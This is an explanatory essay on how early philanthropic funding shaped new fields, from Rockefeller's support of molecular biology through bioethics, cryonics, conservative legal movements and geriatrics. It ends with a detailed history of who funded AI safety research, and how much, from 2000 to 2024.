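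The foundation paid for many of the new field's methods and some of its early meetings, but not for everything a field needs. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* didn't appear until 1959, and most of the dedicated jobs came later, when European governments began to set up institutes around 1960. *Institutionalizing molecular biology in post-war europe* links these institutes to economic recovery and national science policy. So the foundation didn't create the field by itself, but it trained many of the people who were ready when larger sums arrived.

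### Was there a shortage of funders?

Dean Rusk, the foundation's president in the 1950s, said it made its decision of 1932–33 partly because the life sciences weren't getting the support their promise justified. We would expect a foundation to say this about its own success, but Kohler's history partly supports the claim, because many scientists wanted to bring physics into biology and hardly anyone offered grants for it.

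In Kohler's account, funders held back because they thought it wrong to choose between individual scientists, feared bad publicity, or had trustees who couldn't judge the proposals. Free riding had little to do with it. Kohler describes no foundation that held back in the hope that another would pay, and the prospect of benefits going to others didn't deter the Rockefeller trustees, whose stated purpose was the well-being of mankind.

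Those benefits were very large, and the foundation could keep almost none of them. Molecular biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms in the early 1970s, some forty years after Weaver's first grants and long after any patent from the 1930s would have expired. Companies then used the technique to make drugs. *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’* gives the history of one of them, Roferon A, a form of the immune protein interferon sold by the Swiss company Roche. Something similar happened outside the programme in 1941, when Weaver arranged the money for Howard Florey to travel from Oxford to America and persuade drug companies to grow the mould that produces penicillin. The foundation did get credit and influence. It still presents molecular biology as one of its achievements, and Kohler thought its methods had helped to shape how US government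 science agencies worked after the war.

Without Weaver, molecular biology would probably still have developed, but later. The Cambridge unit, Avery's laboratory and the post-war government money didn't depend on his programme, though all of them gained from the people and instruments it had supported. Any estimate of the delay is a guess. If it was five years, everything that followed from the field, including its medicines, might have come up to five years later, a large loss compared with the few million dollars a year saved.

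The clearest sign of a shortage of early funders is a field that Weaver decided not to build. Like an investor, he looked for subjects with some past success and a good chance of early results, and he avoided those that others already funded well. He left most of nutrition to government agencies and drug companies because they already funded it well. He put most of his money into biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had departments and recruits. Gilliam describes his method as specialising in an extremely young field, but much of what Weaver paid for was new work at the edges of old fields.

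Biophysics had none of these advantages. In 1938 Weaver called it "an orphan subject". Able young physicists were interested, he wrote, but hesitated to enter a profession that offered little chance of a permanent job. Someone would have had to endow professorships, build laboratories and recruit students all at once, the push required in Kealey and Ricketts's model. The Rockefeller Foundation, the most adventurous science funder of its day, wasn't willing to. Instead, Weaver recommended biophysics to a newly created foundation as a subject for donors with faith and patience.

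## What do other attempts to start fields show?

Molecular biology was a success, and one success can't show how often early money works. Muehlhauser's 2017 study makes the widest comparison, covering eight other fields and movements. He chose them from a long list based on histories of philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He favoured cases with good written histories, and cases that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016, when that field was tiny. He read or skimmed more than fifty books, but looked closely only at bioethics. He allowed himself less than ten hours for the conservative legal movement, and he warns that his impressions of the seven cases other than bioethics are more likely to be mistaken.

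Six of the eight fields grew large, but we can't infer the odds of success from that. Muehlhauser's employer, Coefficient Giving, found "surprisingly little research" on why major funders had succeeded, and commissioned historians to study success stories. Muehlhauser's two disappointing cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, are useful because that work focused on successes.

### Bioethics and the doctors who left room for it

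Bioethics studies moral questions that medicine and biology raise, such as when to stop treating a dying patient. American doctors had long seen these questions as theirs to decide. From the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments made the questions harder, and research scandals drew public attention to them. In the Tuskegee study, for example, government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated.

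The philosopher Daniel Callahan and his neighbour, the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin, founded the first bioethics centre, the Hastings Center, in 1969. It began on the second floor of Callahan's home in Hastings-on-Hudson, near New York. In an essay for the center's fiftieth anniversary, Callahan recalled that neither of them had ever run an organisation or raised money. He had come across the subject while writing a book on abortion with a Ford Foundation grant. The book led him into law, medicine and social science, which no single university department covered. According to the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers*, the founders stayed outside universities because they feared that academic ties would narrow the work.

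*Institute of Society, Ethics and the Life Sciences* (Peck, 1974), an account from inside the Center, says that very little money for serious research was available at the start. The first came from two individuals, John D. Rockefeller III and Elizabeth Dollard. By the end of 1973, six foundations and three federal agencies had also contributed. The money paid for groups of 15 to 20 people who met often, over several years, to discuss one topic, such as death and dying or genetic counselling. Most members were among the Center's 77 fellows, who kept full-time jobs elsewhere. This was a cheap way to bring together enough people to form a field. The Center also took student interns, ran summer workshops and published two journals, which went to about 5,000 members. Individuals paid $15 a year for membership, and at that rate fees would have brought in roughly $75,000 a year. Callahan had expected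 the Center to have a staff of four or five at most.

Andre Hellegers, an obstetrician at Georgetown University in Washington, had a similar idea but set up his Kennedy Institute inside the university. It opened in 1971 with professorships and a degree programme. The Kennedy Foundation (1972) gave it $1.35 million, partly for a building, and reported six months later on what it still wanted to fund. A senior scholar cost $25,000 a year, a doctoral student $6,000 to $8,000, and an information centre about $75,000. Four more scholars, eight students and the information centre would have cost up to about $239,000 a year. Sargent Shriver, who signed the report, wasn't sure whether it was "premature to speak of there being a field of bioethics".

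Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The Kennedy Foundation also sponsored an eleven-day course in ethics related to medicine, and paid for teaching programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. According to the National Academies, the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute were the main source of academic bioethics. Muehlhauser estimates that early funders gave $10 million to $20 million in total between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey thought the field would very likely have been "stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser thinks it would have grown much more slowly, but says this is hard to know.

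Money alone doesn't explain why outsiders could take over medical ethics. European countries had the same new treatments, but bioethicists gained much less authority there. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, blames the American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' main professional body. From 1903 through the 1970s, it left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles alone, so it had no authoritative answer when judges, officials and hospitals wanted one. European medical societies had kept that authority. For example, the Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated euthanasia rules directly with the legal authorities. Baker's comparison is good evidence that the doctors' neglect mattered, but it doesn't rule out a role for money, because European scholars probably had fewer foundations to ask for grants.

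American officials then created much of the demand. In 1983 only 4.3 per cent of the larger hospitals in a national survey had an ethics committee. A presidential commission recommended such committees and published a model law for setting them up, and Baker reports that 60 per cent of hospitals had one by 1985. The committees and medical schools both needed a text, and they came to use *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which scholars at the Kennedy Institute had written.

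In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught no medical ethics. By 1984, according to Baker, 84 per cent required a course in medical ethics or bioethics in the first two years. Baker's figure is probably too high. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) reports that 84 per cent of responding schools taught "human values" in the first two years in 1985, which is a much looser description than a required ethics course. An AMA survey in 1982 found that 38 of 127 schools required medical ethics, according to *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I*. By 1989 only 43 of the 127 had a separate required course, though 100 covered ethics within other required courses.

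On these figures, the share of schools with a required course rose from zero to about 30 per cent in ten years, which is still fast. Most of the rise came before 1985, when the body that accredits American medical schools told them to teach ethical subjects. The accreditor can't have caused that early rise, so the new centres and the people they trained are a more likely cause.

The later growth of bioethics depended more on people than on grants. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Education* reports that a shortage of trained teachers held the subject back more than the long argument over whether doctors or philosophers should teach it. Medical schools, starting with Penn State's in the early 1970s, had begun to hire philosophers and theologians, and so took over much of the cost. By 2003 there were more than sixty master's programmes. *They Came Around...to Giving a Contract to Georgetown's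 Kennedy Institute*, in Bioethics Today, reports that the National Library of Medicine later gave the institute an $8 million contract for its library.

Donors never entirely stopped funding bioethics. Individuals supply 45 per cent of the Hastings Center's support, and in 2025 the Greenwall Foundation offered stopgap money to bioethics scholars hurt by changes in federal research funding.

### Two fields that made enemies

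Cryonics is the preservation at very low temperatures of people whom medicine can no longer help, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2015 companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom. Eric Drexler and a few others have argued for it since the mid-1980s.

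Neither field has attracted much scientific attention. The simplest explanation is that most scientists doubted that frozen people could be revived or that the machines could work, and they may have been right. But Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of the two fields had also made the same mistakes. They wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they got a lot of press coverage. They also dismissed the neighbouring sciences, cryobiology (the study of living things at low temperatures) and chemistry. Researchers in those sciences resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in large sums of money.

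The cryobiologists fought back, according to Mike Darwin, who is a cryonicist and so not a neutral witness. He says they called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists' professional societies changed their rules to keep cryonicists out and asked existing members with cryonics ties to resign. Cryobiologists also asked California's funeral regulator to investigate, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own.

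Drexler's field lost in a different way, because public money arrived but went to other work. He and other advocates had helped make the word "nanotechnology" famous, and in the early 2000s the US government committed to a National Nanotechnology Initiative. The initiative largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, including in the laboratories of the advocates' critics. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is that work.

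Philanthropists kept both fields going throughout, so lack of money was not the only problem. Muehlhauser stresses that he doesn't know how much difference the hostility made. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of hostility from that of doubts about feasibility, partly because scientists who think an idea is impossible are more likely to be hostile to it.

Many doctors disliked bioethicists, and some told Senate hearings that medicine didn't need much extra ethical analysis. Bioethicists did well anyway because courts, commissions and hospitals wanted their advice and could give it force without doctors' approval. Cryonicists and Drexler had no such audience, and researchers in neighbouring fields controlled the journals, the society memberships and the most natural supply of recruits. A donor to a field in that position can pay salaries, but can't make the people who will judge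 the work think well of it.

### Law, economics and patient conservative donors

Cryonics and nanotechnology aimed to produce a technology. The conservative legal movement, neoliberalism, environmentalism and animal advocacy aimed to change laws and opinions, so they are advocacy movements as much as research fields. Their success depended heavily on elections and court cases.

Muehlhauser's account of the conservative legal movement relies on a 2008 history by the political scientist Steven Teles, which he found unusually impressive. By the 1960s, liberals dominated American law schools and public interest law, with help from the Ford Foundation, which had begun to spend heavily on both in the 1950s. Conservatives wanted to build a comparable movement of their own.

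Their first success was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The economist Friedrich Hayek arranged for the Volker Fund, a conservative charity, to pay for Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to come to Chicago. Early scholars could make contributions with simple economic ideas. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow".

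Law and economics spread largely because of Henry Manne, a law professor and very persistent fundraiser. He ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and later to judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, who later served on the Supreme Court. His fellowships helped economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows found academic jobs. Teles thinks the seminars worked because they were interesting. The networks they produced were a by-product, and he warns that people who set out to build networks directly tend to copy the wrong part of what Manne did.

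The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne, read up on it and was its largest funder for decades. It first paid for programmes at the most prestigious law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up. Eight more universities started programmes or centres between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field between 1985 and 1989, or about $0.9 million a year.

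Other parts of the movement wasted their first grants. Conservatives set up public interest law firms by region, which tied each firm to local businessmen. These donors dropped their free-market principles whenever a government intervention favoured their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this arrangement in a report for the Scaife Foundation. He wanted the firms to specialise by issue, move close to Washington and depend less on business, and he told donors to compete for law students rather than count short-term results. Several foundations withdrew money from the approach he had criticised and funded new grantees, including the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had founded in the early 1980s, and a second set of law firms, which won important Supreme Court cases.

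Teles concludes that the donors did well because they made many small bets, learned from the failures and judged grantees by knowing them personally instead of by numbers. This may be right, but his book would not have included donors who trusted their friends and lost the money, so the approach may look better than it is.

Neoliberalism, a movement to revive free-market economics, took longer. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to discuss how to update nineteenth-century liberalism. War interrupted their work, and in 1947 Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to continue it. He persuaded thinkers and funders to spend decades winning over academics, journalists and think-tank staff before seeking political power. In the 1970s, high inflation and unemployment discredited the economic policies then in use. Neoliberals had alternatives ready, and by about 1980 their ideas dominated policy in Britain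 and the United States.

That is the usual story, and Muehlhauser thinks it leaves out much of the luck and most of the business money. Deregulation, privatisation and free trade were likely to benefit large companies and wealthy people, who promoted these ideas aggressively, especially from the 1970s on. He suspects that this is the biggest single reason for the movement's success. If so, Hayek's patient strategy is a poor guide for a field whose ideas don't help rich people. Business funders may also have been less patient than they appear in the usual story. If much of their money came only in the 1970s, it arrived some thirty years after the first meeting, when the intellectuals had already done the work that companies wanted to use.

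### Movements that lived on small donations

Environmentalism should have been much harder to fund than neoliberalism. Clean air benefits everyone a little, and protecting a wilderness may bring no material benefit to anyone. Many of the movement's campaigns also obstruct wealthy companies.

The environmental movement still grew very quickly. The share of Americans in Gallup polls who chose pollution as a problem that needed more government attention rose from 17 per cent in 1965 to 53 per cent in 1970. Between 1960 and 1985 the Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members to 246,000, the National Audubon Society from 32,000 to 400,000, and the Wilderness Society from 10,000 to 52,000. Thousands of local groups organised the first Earth Day in 1970 with almost no help from large donors.

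According to the political scientist Christopher Bosso, foundations supplied "critical seed capital" to nearly every environmental organisation that started in the 1960s and early 1970s, and several groups depended on them until they had to find other sources. Foundations also helped to fund Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides. The largest groups now get most of their support from individuals and small donors, so their reliance on foundations was temporary, unlike the Hastings Center's.

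Some of the environmental movement's biggest gains owed little to anybody's spending. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major projects. Senator Henry Jackson wrote it with almost no involvement from the main environmental organisations, which had a low opinion of it at first. They later noticed that they could sue agencies that ignored the requirement, and judges read the law's vague wording broadly.

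Animal advocacy is older and developed more slowly. A society against cruelty to animals formed in Liverpool in 1809 and soon failed. The London society that followed in 1824 survives as the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), and activists copied it in Scotland, Ireland, the United States, Australia and elsewhere. The movement declined in the first half of the twentieth century, which included two world wars. Members and small donors have paid for most of it, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, large philanthropists had begun funding it only recently.

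One of the movement's most effective investments was a book. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964) described factory farming and led the philosopher Peter Singer to take up the subject and write *Animal Liberation* (1975). When a colleague of Muehlhauser's asked roughly forty leaders of the movement what first drew them in, more than half named Singer's book. This didn't require a large donor. But major fast food companies didn't begin to require larger cages for hens until 2000, 36 years after Harrison's book. More money might have shortened the wait, since small groups were taking on a large industry, but the history can't prove it.

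### Geriatrics and the Hartford Foundation

Geriatrics, the medicine of old age, already had journals, textbooks and professional societies by the early 1980s, but it was small for a country whose large post-war generation would eventually grow old. The John A. Hartford Foundation decided to leave most of its other areas and concentrate on expanding geriatrics. Hartford was a field-builder but hardly an early funder in the strict sense, because the field already existed.

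By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million, an average of about $800,000 each. That came to roughly $15 million a year for thirty years. It paid for centres, doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, new courses and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers. It also worked with grantees to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject even without foundation funding.

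Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the Hartford Foundation. Hartford was perhaps second in importance only to the Veterans Administration, the government agency that runs hospitals for former soldiers. Some of Hartford's grants had disappointing results, and he found it hard to say whether the foundation got good value.

Even after a rough adjustment for inflation, Hartford spent around ten times as much on geriatrics as the early funders of bioethics spent on that field. A few dozen scholars could write the ethics reports and textbooks that all American doctors would use, but geriatrics needs people to care for patients, and each new doctor or nurse has to learn it. A funder can therefore finish the work in bioethics much sooner than in geriatrics.

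### Free riding, critical mass or neither

| Case | Who paid | What they could gain | How long they stayed | Who paid next | What limited growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Two individuals, several foundations, federal agencies | Credit and influence | A decade or more; some donors still give | Medical schools and universities | Too few trained teachers |
| Cryonics | Mostly philanthropists | Perhaps their own revival | Since the 1960s | Nobody on a large scale | Doubts about feasibility; hostile cryobiologists |
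| Molecular nanotechnology | Mostly philanthropists | Little that they could keep | Since the 1980s | Government, but for rival work | Doubts about feasibility; hostile chemists |
| Conservative legal movement | Olin, Scaife and other foundations; companies | Law that suited their politics or business | Decades | Law schools, for law and economics | Regional firms with ties to local business |
| Neoliberalism | A small group of foundations and wealthy people | Policies that favoured business | More than forty years | Companies, above all from the 1970s | Rival ideas held power until the 1970s |
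| Environmentalism | Foundations at first, alongside members | Benefits shared with everyone | Until groups found other money | Members and small donors | Low public concern until the late 1960s |
| Animal advocacy | Members and small donors | Nothing material | Since 1824 | Large philanthropists, recently | Few large donors; animals can't pay or vote |
| Geriatrics | Hartford | Nothing material | About thirty years | The Veterans Administration was already a major supporter | Schools had little reason to teach it |

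Environmentalism comes closest to the free-riding model. In 1970, more than half of the people Gallup asked wanted the government to do more about pollution. In 1985, the three groups above had about 698,000 members between them, or 0.3 per cent of the US population of some 238 million. Other groups had members too, so the true share who paid was higher, but it was clearly a small minority. The movement grew because a small minority of a large country is still a lot of people. It then won laws and agencies funded by taxes, which are the standard remedy for free riding because everybody has to pay them.

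The local businessmen in the conservative legal movement also behaved much as the theory predicts. Each would have gained from a general rule against government favours but preferred to receive favours himself. Neoliberalism is harder to explain this way. Thousands of companies stood to gain from deregulation, and any one of them could have let the others pay. Some paid anyway, perhaps because the largest had enough at stake, as Kiesling's argument about concentrated benefits would suggest, or perhaps because rich people enjoy funding ideas that flatter them.

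Bioethics and law and economics fit the idea of a missing critical mass better. In both, a few funders paid for people in scattered departments to meet, train successors and write for one another, and universities then took over paying for many of the posts. Law schools also watched each other, so each new programme made the next one more likely. But a model in which lone researchers always lose describes early law and economics poorly. Baird and his colleagues found the work easy and the rewards quick because hardly anybody else was doing it. They needed someone to teach lawyers economics far more than they needed many other researchers in the field.

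Geriatrics fits the public-good case, in which a funder has to keep giving for as long as it wants results. There is no sign that other foundations were waiting for Hartford to move first, and most seem to have preferred other subjects. Similarly, large philanthropists probably stayed away from animal advocacy because few of them cared much about farm animals, which is a disagreement about values rather than free riding.

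Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology fit neither model. Each had some money, and its enthusiasts were trying to persuade scientists who thought its central claim was false.

Historians are unlikely to notice free riding among foundations even where it happens. A programme officer who turns down a proposal because another foundation will probably fund it has no reason to write that down, and histories focus on the foundation that does fund it. Muehlhauser also found very little about how bioethics' first funders had made their decisions, though he noted in 2017 that many of them were still alive to ask. Interviews with any donors who turned down Callahan and Hellegers would test the theory better than another history of those who funded them.

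## Who paid for AI safety research while it was small?

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including systems that act against their developers' intentions. Some of its early funders published their reasons when they made grants, so their motives are easier to study than those of the first funders of bioethics.

### Two institutes and a large gift

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the field's first organisation, the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its early donors included PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded a second organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford University in 2005.

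As late as 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did almost all the work in AI safety. Together they spent $1.75 million on it that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). FHI mostly studied broad questions of strategy. MIRI had a narrow technical programme that put little emphasis on deep learning, the approach behind today's AI systems. Early funders gave bioethics a similar sum each year in the 1970s, when a dollar bought several times as much.

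Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and brought the subject to a wider public. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that more than 8,000 people signed an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. A research agenda accompanied the letter. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that Tallinn had helped to found. FLI passed money on to researchers, many of them in universities, and Open Philanthropy also gave money through FLI.

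FLI's grants took a while to turn into research. Because university bureaucracies take months to pass money on, AI Impacts assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of the money in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. Even so, more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes by 2016, and FLI supplied most of the money for technical work in universities. Its grants were due to end in 2018, as were those that supported FHI, and AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff".

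### Open Philanthropy and the donors around it

Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. That year it gave MIRI $500,000 "despite strong reservations" about the institute's research, and in 2017 it awarded MIRI another $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017). It also gave FHI $1,995,425 in March 2017 (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017).

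That July, Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) announced $403,890 for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell had founded at Berkeley in 2016. All of these grants were small compared with the $30 million Open Philanthropy promised to OpenAI the same year.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, has the most detailed figures on later donors and was updated in January 2025. He estimates that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, out of its roughly $2.8 billion in total spending. Tallinn became the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019 and has given about $53 million to AI safety projects. The Long-Term Future Fund often gives grants to individuals who want to retrain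 or work independently. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. About 40 per cent of the fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

Cryptocurrency fortunes supplied much of the rest. Rising prices led to a series of gifts to MIRI in 2017. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave MIRI $4 million, and an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million. That same year, FLI received a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million on paper, about twice what Open Philanthropy had ever spent on AI safety. Selling that much of the currency at once would have lowered its price.

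In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up the Future Fund. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt in November, and many recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August.

By 2024 the field had only a handful of large charitable funders. The three that McAleese tracked most closely gave about $80.8 million that year, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, or 79 per cent.

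### Counting the money and the people

No official body collected statistics on AI safety research, so every figure below is an estimate by someone connected with the field. The earlier funding figures come from AI Impacts and most of the later ones from McAleese, who also cites the career advice charity 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Toby Ord. The figures on researchers come mainly from McAleese's 2022 post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which also collects earlier guesses, including one by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours.

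| Year | Money | How estimated | Researchers | How estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of MIRI and FHI | No estimate | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Budgets, plus a few company researchers | No estimate | |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | As for 2015, plus FLI grants as recipients spent them | 7 at MIRI and 3 to 4 at Google DeepMind, the two largest technical groups | Staff numbers and hiring gossip |
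| 2017 | $10.5 million | A loose forecast in February | About 30 | Todd's figure, from 2022 |
| 2019 | About $40 million | 80,000 Hours, from Open Philanthropy's grant records | No estimate | |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Ord's range | About 50, technical only | A news article |
| 2021 | No estimate | | Under 100, technical only | A presentation |
| 2022 | No full total | FTX's fund alone gave about $32 million | About 300 technical and 100 other | McAleese's count, organisation by organisation |
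| 2023 | About $80 million, or $123 million with companies and universities | Grant records of three funders; staff numbers and salaries for companies | No estimate | |
| 2024 | About $81 million | Grant records of the same three funders | No estimate | |

The jump between 2017 and 2019 is partly due to a change of method. AI Impacts tried to count money in the year researchers spent it, while McAleese and 80,000 Hours relied on grant records, which count a large multi-year grant entirely in the year it was awarded. Counted that second way, four of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants, to OpenAI, MIRI, FHI and Berkeley, would come to $36.1 million, more than three times the AI Impacts forecast for the entire field.

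Spending also grew faster than research effort. AI Impacts counted $300,000 a year for each company researcher, and estimated that someone who moved from a poorly paid non-profit job to OpenAI would appear to cost about ten times as much. McAleese doubled the typical salary to allow for computers, offices and other costs, and estimated that the safety teams at four companies cost $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

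Totals for the last few years probably miss some grants. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which adds up several grant databases, notes that Open Philanthropy hadn't yet published some of its 2024 grants and would never publish others. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated $189 million a year by counting more sources. But $30 million of that was a guess at how much of its cryptocurrency gift FLI would spend each year, and another commenter expected FLI to spend far less.

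The head counts are rougher. For 2022, McAleese went through organisations' websites, asked some employees, and used LinkedIn where he had nothing better. One reader argued that the non-technical count should be about 55, not 100, and McAleese accepted some of the reader's corrections. Other estimates of technical researchers that year ranged from 100 to 200. When he repeated the count for 2025, a reader objected that it covered only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so missed academics who do the same work under another name.

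The field has clearly grown. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 69 technical groups, only 13 of which began before 2020. Even that may exaggerate the early field, because McAleese dated company teams from the founding of the company, but Google DeepMind hired most of its first safety researchers at the end of 2016.

### Free riding, doubt and embarrassment

Almost everyone would benefit from avoiding an AI disaster, so free riding may be why governments and the general public paid so little, though most had presumably never heard of the problem. Free riding is a less convincing explanation for the few people who had heard of it and had money to give. Musk and Open Philanthropy, for example, shared the cost of a research centre linked to FHI. Open Philanthropy later supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety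 research in 2023 and 2024.

Two facts, however, suggest that some funders give less when others arrive. Thiel's last gifts appear to date from 2015, just as Musk and Open Philanthropy arrived. He may have stopped because they had started giving, but donors also lose interest or fall out with the people they fund. And in a comment written after FTX's collapse, Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, said he thought it was giving too little to reduce catastrophic risks, partly because FTX's fund no longer existed. A funder who gives more when another disappears probably gives less when another arrives, as GiveWell did with the deworming charity.

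Donors' reluctance to provide too much of an organisation's budget could have had the same effect as free riding. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) said that Open Philanthropy often hesitated to provide too large a share. If every large donor insists on paying no more than half, an organisation that attracts only one of them can't raise more than twice what its small donors give. But Open Philanthropy said it had already gone beyond the share it was comfortable with for other groups in this field.

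Doubt about the problem fits the record better. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a young community that was still debating whether and when its fears would come true, and noted that it had no independent conference. Spending grew as more people took those fears seriously, starting with the attention that followed Bostrom's book. But the timing doesn't show which caused which, because the money also paid for people whose work made the fears more credible.

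A donor could also think the problem mattered but doubt the research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff were unconvinced that MIRI's approach was better than other directions, and found it hard to judge the technical quality of its papers. These doubts were a reason, unrelated to other donors, to start with $500,000. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) makes the general point that virtually no funding in an area can be a sign "of great promise but also great uncertainty".

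The reputational explanation overlaps with doubt, because backing an idea is embarrassing mainly when other people think it is false. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally, told Transformer that academics were as suspicious as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky called AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, "a weird field" without real academic departments. He said that forecasting the future, another of his interests, has low prestige and is hard to explain to one's extended family. But he said this drew him to such subjects, since a philanthropist is most likely to find a big win where no institutions exist.

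The list of donors is the best evidence that reputation mattered. Nearly all the large donors were technology or cryptocurrency entrepreneurs who were spending their own money and had no sceptical trustees to persuade. McAleese lists none of the older science foundations among the major funders, and an officer at one of them would have had more to lose than Tallinn did. But entrepreneurs were also more likely than most people to believe that AI would become powerful, so the foundations could have stayed out because they doubted this, rather than to protect their reputations.

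Doubt therefore probably explains more of the early shortage than reputation does, and free riding among donors explains the least. The field also had few organisations to fund. In 2014 a convinced donor could choose between two institutes, and the funder that later became the field's largest found one institute's research programme hard to assess.

### Did a few funders choose the field's ideas?

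Transformer notes that many funders of AI safety research have strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, the very long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, and they think these activities reinforce one another.

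To show how, they describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career on the advice of online forums, and ends up building language models at a company while reading safety papers on the same forums. They add that the FTX fund's grants expanded the community and its influence over how outsiders think about AI. Their article appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors, who complain that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish.

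Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, reports more direct evidence that money shaped the field. The programmes that train new researchers, such as MATS, depend on a small circle of donors close to effective altruism. METR, which tests advanced AI models, began as a project of a centre founded by a former OpenAI employee who is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, "misguided". He blamed the views of the AI company Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers linked to them. Language researchers complained that the newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods.

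At McAleese's average of $1.67 million per grant, Open Philanthropy's $336 million amounts to about 200 grants over its entire history, which suggests that few decisions were involved. If its staff misjudged which kinds of research were promising, researchers had few other funders to turn to.

Defenders of the field acknowledge that it is close-knit. The publication Transformer says this is unsurprising because researchers worked almost alone for most of a decade, and that effective altruists dominate the funding partly because they took the problem seriously early. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other sciences. Reviewers in computer science are also overworked, and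 some have ChatGPT do their reviews.

The early grants also widened the field. In 2014 it had one technical programme, which paid little attention to deep learning. Musk's money supported many small academic projects, and AI Impacts called the result "very diverse". Open Philanthropy then put far more into OpenAI, which worked on deep learning, than into MIRI. This influenced what the field regarded as good work, but arguably for the better, because deep learning turned out to be the technology that mattered.

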